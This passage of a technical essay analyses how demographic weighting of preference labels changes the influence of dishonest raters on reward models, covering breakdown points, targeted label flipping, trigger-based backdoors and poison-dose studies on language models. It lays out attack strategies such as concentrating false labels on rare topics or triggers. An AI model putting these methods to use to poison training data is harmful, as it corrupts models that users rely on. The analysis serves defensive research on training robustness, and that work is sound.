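The ceiling can also fail on individual comparisons. Every rater in the running example judges the same pair, but real datasets often have only a few labels per pair. If the developer calculates the weights from the whole pool, a member of D has a weight of 10 on every pair they judge, regardless of who else judges it. Suppose six people compare two responses and one of them is from D. That person holds 10 / (10 + 5 × 0.909), or 69%, of the weight on that pair and can outvote the other five. It would take 11 majority raters to match them. An attacker who cares about only one prompt may therefore need only one rater from D. Across the whole dataset, D still holds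 only 10% of the weight, because most pairs have no rater from D.

### Breakdown points

Statisticians often use the breakdown point to summarise how well an estimate withstands corruption. It is the smallest share of corrupted inputs that lets an attacker move the estimate as far as they like. David Donoho and Peter Huber introduced the finite-sample version in 1983, with one definition for attackers who replace data and another for those who add it.

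If raters can give any number as a score, a single extreme score can move the mean by any amount, but the median stays within the range of honest scores as long as most raters are honest. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) notes that the mean has the worst possible breakdown point. The median has the highest breakdown point, 50%, among estimators that shift and rescale with the data.

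The breakdown point is a poor measure of the danger to weighted preference labels. A's share is a weighted mean of votes that are either 0 or 1, so it always stays between 0% and 100% and never breaks down under the original definition. *Trimming Stability Selection increases variable selection robustness* (2021) describes a possible adaptation for bounded estimates that treats reaching the end of the range as a breakdown, though statisticians have debated whether it should count. To bring A's share to 0%, the attacker would have to take over all 512 raters who prefer A, whether or not the votes are weighted.

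If raters gave unbounded scores instead of votes, the breakdown point of the mean would not depend on the weights. One rater, even with a tiny weight, could move the mean anywhere by giving an extreme enough score.

The breakdown point of a weighted median depends on the weights. El Asri, Blanke and Gabriel (2014) prove this for a broad class of estimators that includes the median, in *Weighted M-estimators for multivariate clustered data*. Their proof turns weights into copies, much as PAIR did with labels, so corrupting one observation corrupts all of its copies. To break a weighted median, an attacker must therefore corrupt observations that together hold half the weight, and needs the fewest by starting with the largest weight and working down. They also show that weights can never raise the breakdown point above that of the unweighted estimator.

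In the running example, half the total weight is 500. The ten members of D hold 100, and the attacker needs 440 more raters, with a weight of 0.909 each, to reach the other 400. The weighted median therefore breaks down with 450 corrupted raters, compared with 500 for the unweighted one. The same is true for bounded scores, because corrupted raters with half the weight can move the median to the end of the scale. The difference is similarly small for insertion, where the attacker would need at least 904 newcomers, 52 of them in D, instead of 1,000.

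More uneven weights can greatly lower the breakdown point. With five strata like D, the median breaks down with 50 corrupted raters, or 5% of the pool. El Asri and colleagues simulated 100 observations in ten clusters and chose the weights that made the estimate as precise as possible. The breakdown point fell from 50% to between 21% and 46%. In the worst case, one cluster had 64 observations and the other nine had four each. When observations within a cluster were strongly correlated, each observation in a small cluster got about 15 times the weight of one in the large cluster, so 21 observations held half the weight. These weights reduced the noise, whereas post-stratification weights usually increase it, but both kinds make an estimate depend on fewer people.

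In the most extreme case, one observation outweighs all the others combined. *Robustness of Generalized Median Computation for Consensus Learning in Arbitrary Spaces* (2025) points out that corrupting this one observation is enough to break a weighted median. This applies to the single member of D among six raters, because the median of yes-or-no votes is the majority's choice.

### Small shifts and close decisions

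An attacker rarely needs complete control. The table below shows how far an attacker could lower A's share in the running example by taking over the most useful raters first.

| Raters taken over | A's lowest share with weights | A's lowest share without weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| 3 | 49.0% | 50.9% |
| 6 | 46.0% | 50.6% |
| 50 | 42.0% | 46.2% |
| 250 | 23.8% | 26.2% |
| 512 | 0% | 0% |

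The first six corrupted raters shift the aggregate ten times as far with weights as without. By then the attacker has corrupted every member of D who prefers A, and each further rater shifts the aggregate slightly less than without weights. The breakdown point describes the bottom of the table, where weights hardly matter. The top rows are more relevant to a close decision, because a few corrupted raters can reverse it.

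*The Threshold Breakdown Point* (Ke and Avella Medina, 2026) proposes a measure for such cases, the smallest share of observations that someone would have to change to move an estimate by a chosen amount. The paper also defines the reverse measure, the largest shift that someone can cause by changing a given number of observations. The table shows this shift for A's share in one direction. Both measures extend to decisions. In the running example, an attacker can reverse the decision in favour of A by changing 0.3% of the labels when they are weighted and 1.3% when they are not.

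For a developer with a close result, the traditional breakdown point is more likely to be too reassuring. Ke and Avella Medina criticise it as too pessimistic because it considers only the worst contamination, but one of their own examples shows the opposite problem. They reanalysed a small trial comparing the effects of calcium and a placebo on blood pressure, in which the smaller group had ten people. They used robust estimators that do not break down until half of that group is corrupted. But changing one person's reading was enough to make a non-significant difference significant at the 5% level, though not at the 0.1% level.

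Stratum D also has ten people, and developers may want to know what D itself prefers. Each member moves that estimate by 10 percentage points. Replacing two A voters with B voters would reduce D's support for A from 60% to 40%, and adding three B voters instead would reduce it to 46%. If D's members gave scores, five corrupted raters would break the group's median. Because a breakdown point is a proportion, D's median has the same one, 50%, as an unweighted median of the whole pool, which would take 500 corrupted raters to break.

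The estimate for D is this fragile with or without weights, but weighting increases its effect on the overall result. Corrupting all of D could lower A's overall share by 6 points with weights, compared with at most 0.6 points without them.

### Random errors and targeted corruption

Careless raters are probably more common than attackers, but they usually do much less harm than the same number of attackers. If three randomly chosen members of D answered by tossing a coin, A's expected share would fall from 52% to 51.7%. Its actual share would drop below 50% only if all three had preferred A and all three coins came up B. The probability of that is 1 in 48, whereas three attackers who choose their targets would push A below 50% every time.

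On average, random answers move a result towards 50% but not past it. If a tenth of all labels in the example were random, A's expected share would be 51.8%. But weighting makes the result vary more by chance. With weights, if all ten members of D answered at random, A's expected share would be 51%, and its actual share would have a 17% probability of falling below 50%. Without weights, A's share could not fall below 50.6%.

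Careless raters can err in the same direction. Three members of D who always choose the longer response would have the same effect as three attackers whenever B is longer. The same could happen if they all gave the task to the same chatbot and it chose B.

Votes from the Arena website show how much targeting matters. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by other researchers on random and targeted corruption. In one case study, replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. In another, attackers could significantly change the top of the ranking by adding a few hundred votes to 1.7 million (about 0.02%). The two studies measured different outcomes, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but the gap between them is very large.

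Huang and colleagues asked how few votes someone would have to remove to change the ranking. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the score gap between two models, removed the votes that contributed most, and recalculated the scores exactly. In a dataset of 57,477 human votes, removing two was enough to change the top-ranked model. The method may miss even smaller sets of votes, but the exact recalculation confirms every change it finds.

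In both votes, the second-ranked model, a version of GPT-4, unexpectedly lost, once to the model ranked 43rd and once to the model ranked 45th. Arena scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, in which a vote pulls on the scores more strongly when its outcome was less likely. Some votes can therefore have far more influence than others even without demographic weights. If one of these voters had a weight of 10, the vote would pull ten times as strongly.

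Missing raters can also change the result, even if every rater is honest. In the running example, A would lose its majority if four of the six members of D who prefer A had not signed up. If all the absent supporters of A came from outside D, it would take 44 of them. Without weights, it would take 25, whichever groups they came from. The standard error of 2.1 points reflects the same fragility.

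The number of votes needed to change a ranking depends as much on the size of the lead as on the size of the pool. Huang and colleagues found that rankings were more sensitive when the scores of two models were close, and the GPT-4 version that moved into first place had been in more comparisons than any other model. The most robust of the language model rankings they examined came from one of the smallest datasets, MT-bench, in which experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. Changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%.

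## From a skewed aggregate to a poisoned reward model

In the running example, an attacker has to outvote honest raters who judge the same two responses. In real training data, many prompts get only one label, so there may be nobody to outvote. The reward model has to learn from these scattered labels how to score responses to prompts it has never seen. An attacker can exploit this by concentrating on prompts that hardly anyone else labels.

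### Labels without competition

Suppose each of the 1,000 raters writes 100 prompts and compares two responses to each, which makes 100,000 labels. Raters outside D write 30 of the prompts about a certain medicine, and one dishonest member of D writes another 20. Without weights, the dishonest rater supplies 40% of the labels on the medicine. With weights, the 20 dishonest labels count as 200 and the 30 honest ones as 27, so the dishonest rater's share rises to 88%. The 10% ceiling on D's total weight does not limit its share of the weight on a rare topic or a single pair.

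If nobody else had written about the medicine, the dishonest rater would have all the weight on that topic even in an unweighted dataset. Honest labels on other topics would still partly counteract the dishonest ones, because what the reward model learns about medicines in general affects its scores for this one.

An attacker can avoid most of that resistance with a trigger, a word or phrase that honest raters do not use in their prompts. If the dishonest labels favour harmful answers only when the trigger is present, the model may learn a backdoor and behave normally until someone uses the trigger. Raters can plant a trigger only if they write the prompts themselves, as they do on Arena and did for PRISM. Raters who receive finished prompts and responses can only choose which labels to falsify, so a rare topic is a more realistic target for them.

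Damage from poisoning is also harder to notice when the target is rare. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) tested this on an audio classifier by relabelling 48 recordings of trucks as cars. These were 0.5% of the training data but roughly a sixth of the truck recordings, since trucks made up only about 3% of the data. The classifier then classified 95.7% of trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Even if a classifier gets every example of one class wrong, its overall accuracy can fall by no more than that class's share of the test data. A developer who checks only a reward model's average accuracy could miss a poisoned topic for the same reason.

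### The doses in poisoning experiments

Researchers usually report the size of an attack as the poisoned share of the training data. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) summarizes early attacks on preference data as needing between 1% and 5%. In one of them, a single word triggered harmful answers.

*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) describes two more results from 2024. In an attack called RankPoison, a dishonest annotator flipped labels in favour of longer responses. The language model then wrote noticeably longer answers, in one version only when a prompt began with a certain word. In PoisonBench, which compared many models and attacks, the change in behaviour had a log-linear relationship with the share of poisoned preference labels, and small shares had clear effects.

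More recent attacks target a kind of user or behaviour instead of relying on a fixed trigger phrase. Dutta and colleagues targeted people who make violent requests in an angry tone. Their attacker is an annotator who can also edit prompts and controls a small part of the data. They trained the language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and applies a loss of the same form directly to the language model. The resulting model gave harmful answers even to angry phrasings absent from the training data, and did so more often than models poisoned with fixed triggers. It still behaved normally for other users.

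Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, attacked reward models themselves. They trained two small ones on about 102,000 comparisons, mostly about safety, and looked for patterns of internal activity that distinguished safe responses from unsafe ones. They used these patterns to rank the comparisons by how strongly each one taught safety. The models originally scored 92 and 95 out of 100 on a standard safety test. Flipping a small number of labels at the top of the ranking greatly reduced those scores but barely affected the models' scores for ordinary chat.

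Choosing labels this way requires access to the whole dataset and a trained reward model, so this is an insider's attack. A rater can falsify only their own labels and has to guess which ones matter. Shi and colleagues tested only the reward models, but an attacker who wants to change a chatbot needs the damage to persist through the reinforcement learning that follows.

An experiment by Abbas and colleagues shows that such an attack may harm one group of users more than others. They added prompts in African American Vernacular English, paired with toxic answers, to the ordinary training examples for two small language models. The models learned from sample answers (instruction tuning) instead of comparisons. When the toxic examples made up 1% of the data, or about 40 of 4,000 examples, the smaller model became markedly more toxic towards people writing in that dialect, but its answers to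 the same prompts in standard English changed little.

If the members of D have their own dialect or concerns, they probably write most of the prompts that use that dialect or raise those concerns. A dishonest member then competes mainly with the other nine to influence how the reward model scores responses to those prompts. Because all ten have the same weight, the weighting doesn't change their influence relative to each other, but it does increase the effect of their combined labels on the reward model.

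### Whether the share or the number matters

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the success of an attack often depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the data, so adding honest labels may not dilute the attack. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. With 250 such documents, every model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

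Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned a finished chatbot on examples of refusing harmful requests, mixed with poisoned examples of complying after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for users called Michael. A copy of the original model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction, the copy answered in German for 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others.

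Their explanation is that, with only the poisoned lists, the German habit could be tied to either the task or the name. Clean lists without the name rule out the task. Honest labels on ordinary prompts might similarly help a reward model connect a dishonest pattern with its trigger.

Poisoning still required a minimum number of examples. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues used outdated bird names to make a model talk like someone from the 19th century. When a large training set contained 600 poisoned examples, 77% of the model's answers to Michael sounded this way, compared with only 8% when a set of the same size contained 100.

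Theoretical work on preference labels seems to point the other way. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds on how many comparisons an attacker has to add to make a model adopt a chosen behaviour. The bounds depend on the size of the existing dataset, and according to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), the number of added comparisons needed grows in proportion to that size.

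Yang and colleagues study flipped labels in a version of DPO simple enough to give exact results. The same reasoning works for a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of a response's features. During training, a label for A pulls the score gap in A's favour with a strength of 1 − σ(gap). If the label is flipped, it pulls the other way with a strength of σ(gap). The two strengths add up to 1, so a flip changes the pull by the same amount whatever the gap. Demographic weights would multiply this amount, so flipping one label from D would have the same effect as flipping 11 majority raters' labels on the same pair.

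To hold the model at a target, the attacker needs enough flipped labels to cancel the pull of the honest labels away from it. Doubling the number of honest labels of the same kind doubles that pull, so the attacker needs twice as many flips. In this setting, the attack's success therefore depends on the share of labels that are flipped.

The disagreement with the experiments largely disappears if the attacker uses a trigger. In the simple model, honest labels don't counteract poisoned ones on a feature that never occurs in honest data. Only regularisation, a penalty that keeps the parameters from moving far, limits the attacker's effect, and it need not grow with the dataset. So the share of poisoned labels should matter for an attacker who wants to change a model's general behaviour, and the number of poisoned labels for one who plants a backdoor. This explanation is plausible but not established,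 because neither Souly's nor Clarke's group used preference labels.

Yang and colleagues also propose a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026). Since the possible effect of each flip is known before training, they suggest removing or down-weighting the comparisons where a flip would do the most harm. They do not consider demographic weights. If a developer combined this defence with such weights, D's comparisons would rank among the most harmful to flip because of their weight, and the defence would tend to remove the labels that the weights were meant to strengthen.

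### From doses to people

If all raters label equally often, one member of D supplies 1% of the training weight and five supply 5%, which covers the range of the early attacks. An attacker using majority raters would need 11 to supply 1% and 55 to supply 5%. In a pool without weights, the attacker would need 10 and 50.

That conversion is right only if one poisoned label with a weight of 10 does as much damage as ten poisoned labels with a weight of 1. At the other extreme, only the number of poisoned labels matters, so a member of D has no more influence than anyone else.

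| Dose | Members of D needed if weight counts in full | Members of D needed if only the number of labels counts | Raters needed without weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 5% | 5 | 50 (D has only 10) | 50 |

The table assumes that dishonest raters falsify everything they label. If a member of D falsifies only one label in ten to avoid notice, those false labels carry 0.1% of the weight, and all ten members would have to do the same to reach 1%.

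If the attack's success depends on the share of examples that are poisoned, a larger pool makes it harder, as it does for a vote. With 100 times as many raters in every stratum, a dose of 1% takes 100 members of D. A larger pool gives no protection if the attack needs only a fixed number of examples. Three raters with 100 labels each could supply 250 poisoned examples to a pool of any size, whichever stratum they belonged to. The figure of 250 comes from documents that taught a model to write gibberish, so the number for preference labels could be quite different.

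Sana and colleagues divide a rater's weight by their number of comparisons, which limits the rater's total weight but not the number of examples they contribute. A member of D who labelled 1,000 pairs instead of 100 would still have about 1% of the weight, but it would be spread over ten times as many different prompts.

### Ten copies or ten different examples

Giving a label a high weight in effect duplicates it, whereas poisoning experiments usually increase the amount of poisoned data by adding different examples. No published study seems to have compared the two for preference labels, so it is unclear whether 100 poisoned labels with a weight of 10 each do as much harm as 1,000 different ones with a weight of 1.

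Related research suggests that copies of one label often do less than the same number of different labels. In Yang and colleagues' simple model, ten copies all push the parameters in one direction, while ten different labels can combine to reach targets that no single label could. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports that spreading the poison over a diverse set of tasks was key to making a model fail on new tasks. *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (2025) examines a similar question for image classifiers. Repeating an image also repeats its accidental details, which the classifier may start to treat as meaningful. This happens less with new variations of the image.

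However, repetition helps some attacks. Dutta and colleagues point out that an attacker with a limited number of poisoned examples has to choose between covering many phrasings, which makes the backdoor work more broadly, and repeating a few, which strengthens it near the phrases used.

An upweighted rater may therefore be most dangerous with a narrow target, such as one product name, where every label carries nearly the same information. Making a model behave badly across a broad subject probably takes more variety than the weight alone can provide. A member of D who labels 100 pairs can supply some of that variety, and the weight multiplies the influence of each label.

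### One heavy label in a training step

Copies and weights also act differently during training. A developer rarely computes the loss on the whole dataset at once. Instead, the training procedure draws a small random batch of labels, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss on that batch, and moves on to the next. The size of the push from one label is:

push = weight × (1 − σ(score gap)) × how strongly the parameters affect the gap

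The score gap here is the score of the response the rater preferred minus the score of the one they rejected. A single label with 11 times the weight of the others gives one large push, whereas 11 copies of a label would mostly land in different batches and give 11 small pushes.

Suppose a batch has 32 labels and the developer divides the weighted loss by the batch's total weight (self-normalising). If exactly one label is from D, it has 10 / (10 + 31 × 0.909), or 26%, of the weight, compared with 3% in an unweighted batch. About 23% of batches contain exactly one label from D and 72% contain none, so D has no influence on most steps and a large influence on the rest.

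A dishonest label can push even harder than its weight implies. Suppose the reward model already ranks every pair in the batch correctly, with a score gap of 2. Each honest label then has a factor of 1 − σ(2), or 0.12, because the reward model has little left to learn from it. A dishonest label from D contradicts the reward model, so its factor is σ(2), or 0.88. If the parameters affect every gap equally strongly, that label accounts for 72% of the combined size of the pushes, though honest labels that push the other way may cancel part of it.

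Self-normalising lowers D's average share of the weight, because a batch's total weight is higher when it contains D's labels, and dividing by that total shrinks them. In batches of 32, D averages about 8% of the weight instead of the intended 10%. In batches of 256, the size Shi and colleagues used, it would average 9.7%. Dividing by the number of labels instead keeps D's average share at 10% but allows larger jumps.

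These jumps can make weighted training unstable. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) compares weighting with drawing scarce groups more often. It calculates the weights with the same formula as post-stratification. Both methods minimize the same total loss, but individual steps vary more with weighting. The paper's expression for this variation contains the same sum as the design effect, so in the running example weighting raises the average squared push by a factor of 1.82 if pushes from the two groups are otherwise equally large.

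An and colleagues illustrate the danger with a model that has one parameter and two possible solutions, each favoured by one group. One group made up 60% of the population but only 10% of the sample, so its members had a weight of 6. The solution it favoured was also the better one for the population. Weighted training started next to that solution but soon jumped to the other. When they sampled the group more often instead of weighting it, training stayed near the better solution.

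When such a model trains on one example at a time, their stability condition implies that a group's preferred solution stays stable only up to a certain step size, and weighting divides that limit by the group's weight. For D, the limit would be a tenth as large. Real reward models have far more parameters and train on batches, which average out some of the variation, so the factor of ten does not carry over directly.

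Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, found the same trade-off when training translation systems on one common language and one rare one. They prove that weighting and more frequent sampling are equivalent if every step uses the full dataset. When each step used only a batch of the data, step size varied more with weighting (a variance of 2.25) than with more frequent sampling (0.62). More frequent sampling also made the system learn faster, but heavy oversampling made it overfit the rare language, learning the particular training sentences too closely. Sampling D's labels more often would make training smoother, but the reward model might memorise the opinions of ten people.

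The difference could also matter to an attacker. Souly and colleagues varied the density of poisoned examples in batches from 10% to 50%, and found that it took more poisoned examples to create a backdoor when the batches were denser. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned examples. They don't expect this to matter in realistic attacks, where poisoned examples are rarely concentrated in one batch. Weighting could make it matter, because a single label from D has 26% of the weight in a batch of 32. If they are right, that label would help the attacker less than ten separate ones.

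### Whether the weights last

Weights can also lose their effect if training goes on long enough. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in pictures and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. At first, the networks favoured the heavier class. After 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, the weights had almost no visible effect. For an average test image, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on the label. Networks with the same class weights but different random starting points agreed about as often (78%).

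This happens because a large network can eventually fit every training label, and weights matter only when fitting one label means misfitting another. Further training mostly increases the score gaps. For a large gap, the loss is approximately e^(−gap), so multiplying it by 10 is the same as reducing the gap by 2.3, because ln 10 ≈ 2.3. That reduction is large when gaps are around 2 and negligible when they are around 50.

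Byrd and Lipton got the same result after flipping 5% of the labels, because the network could memorise the wrong labels too. When they removed examples from one class, the networks favoured the other, and weighting did not correct this. Regularisation restored some of the effect of weighting by keeping the scores from growing without limit. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, also found that weighting had a strong effect early in training that later faded.

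Later papers narrowed down when this happens. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved that if a linear model can fit all labels, weights change the speed of learning but not the final direction. The weights' effect may fade very slowly. The paper's upper limit on the distance from the final direction is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. If the model cannot fit all labels, the weights permanently affect the solution.

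Wang (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, traced the fading of the weights' effect to the shape of the loss rather than the size of the network. With a loss that falls more slowly than e^(−gap), weights kept their effect, and test accuracy was up to 9% higher than with the usual weighted loss. A six-image test in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) fits this account. Weighted and unweighted models ended up close together with the usual loss but kept moving apart with the slower-falling one. Reward models normally use the Bradley–Terry loss, whose shape makes the weights' effect fade.

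For preference data, the effect of the weights depends largely on whether the labels contradict one another. In the running example, the raters disagree about the same pair, so no reward model can fit all their labels. The best score gap always matches the weighted share of 52%, however long training lasts. But if each prompt has only one label, a large enough reward model could eventually fit every label, and the effect of the weights would fade.

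Most reward models probably never reach that point. When Byrd and Lipton trained the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, the effect of the most extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle, whereas developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four. Shi and colleagues trained their reward models for two. In a single epoch, a reward model is trained on each label only once, so it has little chance to memorise it.

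Experiments with preference labels confirm that weights matter in short training runs. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) used a small language model to label comparisons and weighted each label between 0 and 1 by that model's confidence. Larger models trained for five epochs on the weighted labels did better than models trained on the same labels without weights. The results come from single runs. They also do not show what a weight of 10 would do, because the weights only reduced the influence of some labels.

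A developer who trains a reward model for one or two epochs should therefore expect demographic weights to increase the influence of both honest and dishonest members of D. Training for much longer would be a poor defence, because it would weaken the correction that the weights provide for D, and the model could still learn a dishonest label that no honest label contradicts, even if that label had a weight of 1.

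## What research on fair learning shows about small groups and attackers

The most direct evidence that giving small groups more influence helps attackers comes from studies of classifiers, not reward models. Fairness researchers often train classifiers under a fairness constraint, which requires some statistic, such as the error rate, to be the same in every group. Each group's statistic then counts equally, however few people the group contains.

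Post-stratification fixes how much stratum D counts towards the overall result. A fairness constraint goes further than this demographic weighting by requiring the result for D to match the result for everyone else. An attacker who distorts a small group's data can therefore also make a fair classifier worse for the majority.

### An attack on fair classifiers

Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, attacked logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss. The classifier predicted who would reoffend in COMPAS, a dataset of American criminal defendants. Their fairness constraint, equalized odds, requires equal error rates for Black and white defendants, both among those who reoffended and among those who did not. The fairness gap is the larger of these two differences in error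 rates, measured on clean test data, and ranges from 0 (equal error rates) to 1.

The attacker knew the training data and the constraint, and could add examples amounting to 10% of the clean data. The attacker could only choose which real examples to add in one version, and could also flip their labels in the other. The ranges in the table cover both versions.

| Training data | Gap without constraint | Gap with constraint, small deviation allowed | Gap with exact constraint |
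|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Attack built for unconstrained models | 0.26–0.28 | 0.19–0.30 | 0.25–0.27 |
| Attack built for fair models | Not reported | 0.37–0.39 | 0.53–0.55 |

When each model faced the attack built for it, the exactly fair model ended up with about twice the fairness gap of the unconstrained one. But under the attack built for unconstrained models, the two did equally badly. The fairness constraint therefore created a weakness that only an attacker who knows about it can exploit.

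The most effective attack put most of its examples in the smallest subgroup, Black defendants with the rarer of the two labels. The unconstrained model got nearly all of these examples wrong. A fair model had to fit some of them because they changed the error rate that it had to equalize. It got about 20% of them right, and almost 40% when the attacker added twice as many. This reduced its accuracy on the clean data, especially for white defendants, who made up 61% of the training data. With the larger number of added examples, the fair models were hardly more accurate than always predicting the more common label.

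Random errors did much less harm. When Chang and colleagues added the same number of randomly chosen examples with flipped labels, the exactly fair model's gap rose only from 0.07 to 0.10.

The experiment may overstate the effect for two reasons. First, the researchers separated out the examples that were hardest to classify, because accuracy on the full dataset was too low to show the effect of an attack clearly. This left the clean data tidier than real data. Second, a dose of 10% is large, equivalent to 100 newcomers in the running example. On the other hand, neither racial group was scarce, so the experiment did not test a group as small as D, where attackers should in theory need far fewer examples.

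### How far attackers can distort a small group

Konstantinov and Lampert proved in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (2021) that no training method can fully prevent this kind of damage. They assume that an attacker gains control of each training example with probability α and can replace the controlled examples with anything. One of the fairness constraints they study is demographic parity, which requires a classifier to give the positive label equally often in both groups. They measure unfairness as the difference between the two rates.

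They show that, for some learning problems, every training method has at least a 50% chance of producing a classifier that is as accurate as possible but has excess unfairness of at least:

α / (2 × the smaller group's share of the data), up to a maximum of 1

If an attacker controls 0.5% of the data, the excess is 2.5 percentage points when the smaller group makes up 10% of the data and 25 points when it makes up 1%, like D. Collecting more data of the same kind does not reduce the excess. A developer who checks only accuracy would not notice the problem, because the classifier is as accurate as the best one available.

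The proof uses two imaginary populations that need different classifiers. They differ only in a few rare examples, and the attacker adds the opposite examples until the corrupted data from both populations looks the same. A training method that uses only this data cannot distinguish the two populations, so it must produce the wrong classifier for at least one of them.

This is a worst case, based on problems that Konstantinov and Lampert constructed so that the training method had to choose between two classifiers. Neither classifier gave everyone the same label, which would have been perfectly fair, though often useless. They also proved that suitable training methods can keep the damage within a constant factor of these limits if there is enough data.

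Blum and colleagues bounded the change in a group's rate of positive labels by α / ((1 − α) × r + α), where r is the group's share of the honest data. This bound is the attackers' share of the group, because the honest members make up (1 − α) × r of all the data and the attackers add α. When α is much smaller than r, the bound is approximately α / r, twice the lower bound above. Neither formula contains demographic weights, which change only how much a distorted result for D affects the rest of the model.

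### Where randomisation helps

Blum and colleagues wrote their paper partly in response to these pessimistic results. They let the classifier randomise by replacing its usual prediction with a random or fixed answer for a certain fraction of a group's members. The training method can then adjust each group's rate gradually until the constraint holds, without having to switch to a much worse classifier.

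For demographic parity, this limits the loss of accuracy to O(α), so it grows at most in proportion to the attacker's share of the data. Even without a fairness constraint, no method can guarantee better than O(α). The loss is limited because a small group contains few people, even though attackers can move its rate a long way. In the running example, six newcomers could force the classifier to change up to 37.5% of its predictions for D. Since D makes up 1% of the honest data, that is less than 0.4% of all predictions.

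This is less reassuring for a developer who uses demographic weights. If the developer weights D at its population share of 10% when measuring accuracy, the same changes affect 3.75% of predictions. Even without weights, the guarantee covers overall accuracy, not accuracy on D. Blum and colleagues acknowledge that overall accuracy can sometimes stay optimal when corruption has removed almost all the signal from the smaller group.

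Equal opportunity is harder to protect. It requires the classifier to recognise an equal share of the people in each group whose correct label is positive. Randomisation limits the loss to O(√α), and Blum and colleagues prove that no method can do better in the worst case. If α is 1%, √α is 10%, although the actual loss also depends on constants that the notation leaves out.

The square root comes from two ways of limiting the damage. If a group makes up less than about √α of the data, giving up accuracy on it lowers overall accuracy by at most about √α. If the group is larger, attackers can change its rate by only about α / √α, which is also √α. Stratum D is 1% of the data, so its share falls below √α once attackers control more than about 0.01% of the data. Keeping the overall loss small would then mean giving up accuracy on D.

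Randomisation does not protect accuracy under equalized odds, the constraint in Chang and colleagues' experiment. If a group is small enough, the attacker can copy every example in it with the opposite label, so that no classifier can distinguish positive from negative examples in that group. Equalized odds then requires the classifier to do equally badly in the other group, where its error rate rises to 50% if positive and negative examples are equally common. The loss does not shrink as α becomes smaller, provided that the group is correspondingly small.

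A developer could create the same weakness in a reward model by requiring it to agree equally often with every group's choices. The audit of nine reward models measured unfairness by differences in this agreement rate. If ten newcomers joined D and each contradicted a different one of its ten honest members on every pair, any reward model would agree with half of D's labels. To meet the requirement, it would have to agree with only half of every other group's labels too. With post-stratification weights, the same newcomers would reduce support for A to 50% within D, but only from 52% to 51% overall.

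### Training for the worst-off group

Some methods for training language models try to make the result for the worst-off group as good as possible, rather than requiring equal results for all groups. Blum and colleagues briefly consider this goal for classifiers, which they call minimax fairness. They argue informally that it fails if a group makes up about as much of the data as the attacker controls, because the attacker can always cause a high error rate in that group.

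The case for such methods is that ordinary training can serve a minority very badly. In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with opposing preferences. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model correctly predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's. Their method trains a separate reward model for each group. At each step of reinforcement learning, it finds the group whose reward model gives the language model's responses the lowest average score, and adjusts the language model to raise that score.

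Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the idea to DPO, which trains the language model directly on the labels. They minimise the highest of the groups' average losses. Each group has an adjustable share q of the total weight, which rises when its loss is high. A label then has the weight:

weight = q × total number of labels ÷ the group's number of labels

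If each of the 1,000 raters in the running example supplies one label and D's q stays at its population share of 10%, each label from D has a weight of 0.1 × 1,000 / 10 = 10, the same as under post-stratification. If q rises to 50%, that weight rises to 50. As q approaches 100%, it approaches 100, and the weight of everyone else's labels approaches zero. Post-stratification limits D to 10% of the total weight, but that limit doesn't apply when q can rise.

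Bad labels can cause this rise by themselves. If the members of D answer at random, no model can reduce their average loss below 0.69 without memorising individual labels. The training procedure responds to this high loss by giving D more weight, just as it would if the model were neglecting D. Over 1,000 steps with a step size of 0.01, a group with a loss of 0.69 would typically gain weight by a factor of 6.7 relative to a group with a loss of 0.5. A group of careless raters could therefore receive more weight the less useful its labels were.

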